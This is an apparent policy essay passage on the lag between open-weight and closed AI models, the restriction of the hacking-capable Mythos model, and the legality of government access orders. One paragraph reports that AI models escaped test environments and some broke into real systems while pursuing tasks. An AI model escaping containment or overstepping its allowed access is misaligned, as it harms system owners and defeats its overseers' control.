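The usual way to measure the lag is to count the days between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model first scored 150 on 1 March and an open-weight model did so on 1 July, the lag is about four months.

In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the strongest closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using an index that merges many tests, found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June 2026 reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Three to four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability for the best open-weight models, but not for those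 small enough to run on a home graphics card.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag, 4.4 months, by comparing the length of software tasks that open and closed models can complete. If that length doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates for closed models, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as those the best open model can handle.

The lag appears to be longer in hacking, which was the main reason for restricting Mythos. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that in August Britain's AISI, a government institute that tests AI, had estimated a lag of four to seven months.

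An open-weight model would have been due to match Mythos Preview between early October and early November, six to seven months after 7 April. But these estimates of the lag are averages across tests, and Mythos Preview was unusually strong at hacking for its time, so matching it there could take longer. Open-weight models are also further behind unreleased models than the estimates suggest. If a developer uses a model privately for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model catches up four months after that, the developer has had a seven-month lead.

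The chip rule could lengthen the lag. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Slower Chinese releases would keep restrictions on American models effective for longer, unless American developers such as Amazon published equally strong models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer and decided against it.

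### Time for defenders

The main argument for restricting a model like Mythos is that defenders can repair their software before attackers get an equally good tool. Simon Willison accepted this argument on the day of the announcement and judged the limits necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

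How much this delay improves safety depends on how fast people repair flaws. If defenders know of 10,000 flaws and fix 1,000 a month, 3,000 remain when an equal open-weight model appears after seven months. Anthropic describes checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the bottleneck, because the model finds them faster than people can deal with them. More engineers could therefore help as much as a longer restriction.

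The time also benefits some defenders far more than others. About 200 organisations had been offered Mythos Preview by June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. The partners were well chosen, though, because many of them maintain widely used software. When the makers of an operating system fix a flaw, a small hospital is safer as soon as it installs the update, but this doesn't help with software written only for that hospital. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access.

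Vetting customers doesn't help if the danger comes from the model itself. Johnson notes that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments, and some broke into real systems while pursuing a task. Even a trustworthy hospital could have such an accident. This is a strong reason to withhold a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra from all customers until its developer has fixed the problem.

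### Concentrated power and unpublished rules

Restricting a model leaves its abilities with whoever decides on access. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now held powerful means of attacking almost every well-known piece of software. Platformer adds that thieves had much more reason to steal the model. Outside inspection is a better answer than open release, which would have given criminals the same means of attack. Anthropic has since given independent evaluators access to its models similar to that of employees.

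Critics of the government object mainly to the way it used its power. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of new models and stated that it did not authorise licensing. The government issued its order against Anthropic ten days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the threat posed by that order made OpenAI's cooperation voluntary in name only. A president could use such a system to give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or to hold back a company while its competitor released a similar product.

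According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the government completed its review framework in August but had still not published it in October. No other agencies had reviewed the June order, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

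Some critics suspect that the government acted out of a grudge against Anthropic. The two had been in a dispute since the company insisted on safeguards for military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't seriously alarmed by Fable. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against a grudge, because they show that concern about hacking extended to another company. But OpenAI received a request and could keep its preview customers, while Anthropic received an order and lost all users of the affected models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government could have ended the speculation by publishing its reasons.

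The government may need to act on a dangerous model within hours, which is too fast for a public procedure. That justifies a quick temporary order, but not secret standards. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear legal process. On this point, the company and its defenders are closer to the government than the arguments in June suggested.

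Restrictions may also help foreign competitors, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned. A company in Canada that loses access to a model overnight has reason to choose a Chinese or open-weight one that nobody can switch off remotely. The June interruption was probably too short to have much effect, but after a second or third, customers could decide not to rely on American models.

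### Two tiers or temporary delays

Before the June order, economist Miho Tanabe wrote in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* (2026) that AI might split into models for everyone and models for approved users. Whether the split lasted would depend on how soon equally good models became common and how strictly developers and governments controlled access. She considered three outcomes: controlled access spreads, an unstable two-tier system emerges, or control breaks down and the strongest AI becomes available to practically anyone.

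For general ability, the delays of 2026 were short:

| Model | Public's wait |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 63 days, until Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 | 19 days, until Anthropic restored it |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days, until the general release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Less than two months, until GPT-6.2 Astra |

These waits are much shorter than the roughly six months in the UK's Take-Off scenario. None of the measures resembles Aguirre's proposal to keep autonomous general AI out of use until somebody can guarantee its safety. Throughout the year, businesses could buy general agents for ordinary work.

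A lasting two-tier system of access exists for hacking and biology. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ only where Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific work by agents, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. The public therefore gets almost all of the model's general ability, while only vetted organisations can use its full skills in the restricted fields. Eight months after the first announcement, Anthropic had widened the group of vetted organisations but still restricted access to it.

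Short delays could still create a lasting advantage if they became routine. Suppose a new model appears every three months and approved users always get it two months early. They would have exclusive access to the best model two thirds of the time, even though the public eventually gets every model. During those periods, the public's best model would be three months older, so if task length doubles every three months, approved users' agents could handle tasks twice as long. The record of 2026 is too short to establish such a pattern, but neither Anthropic's open-ended pause nor the government's unpublished framework rules it out.
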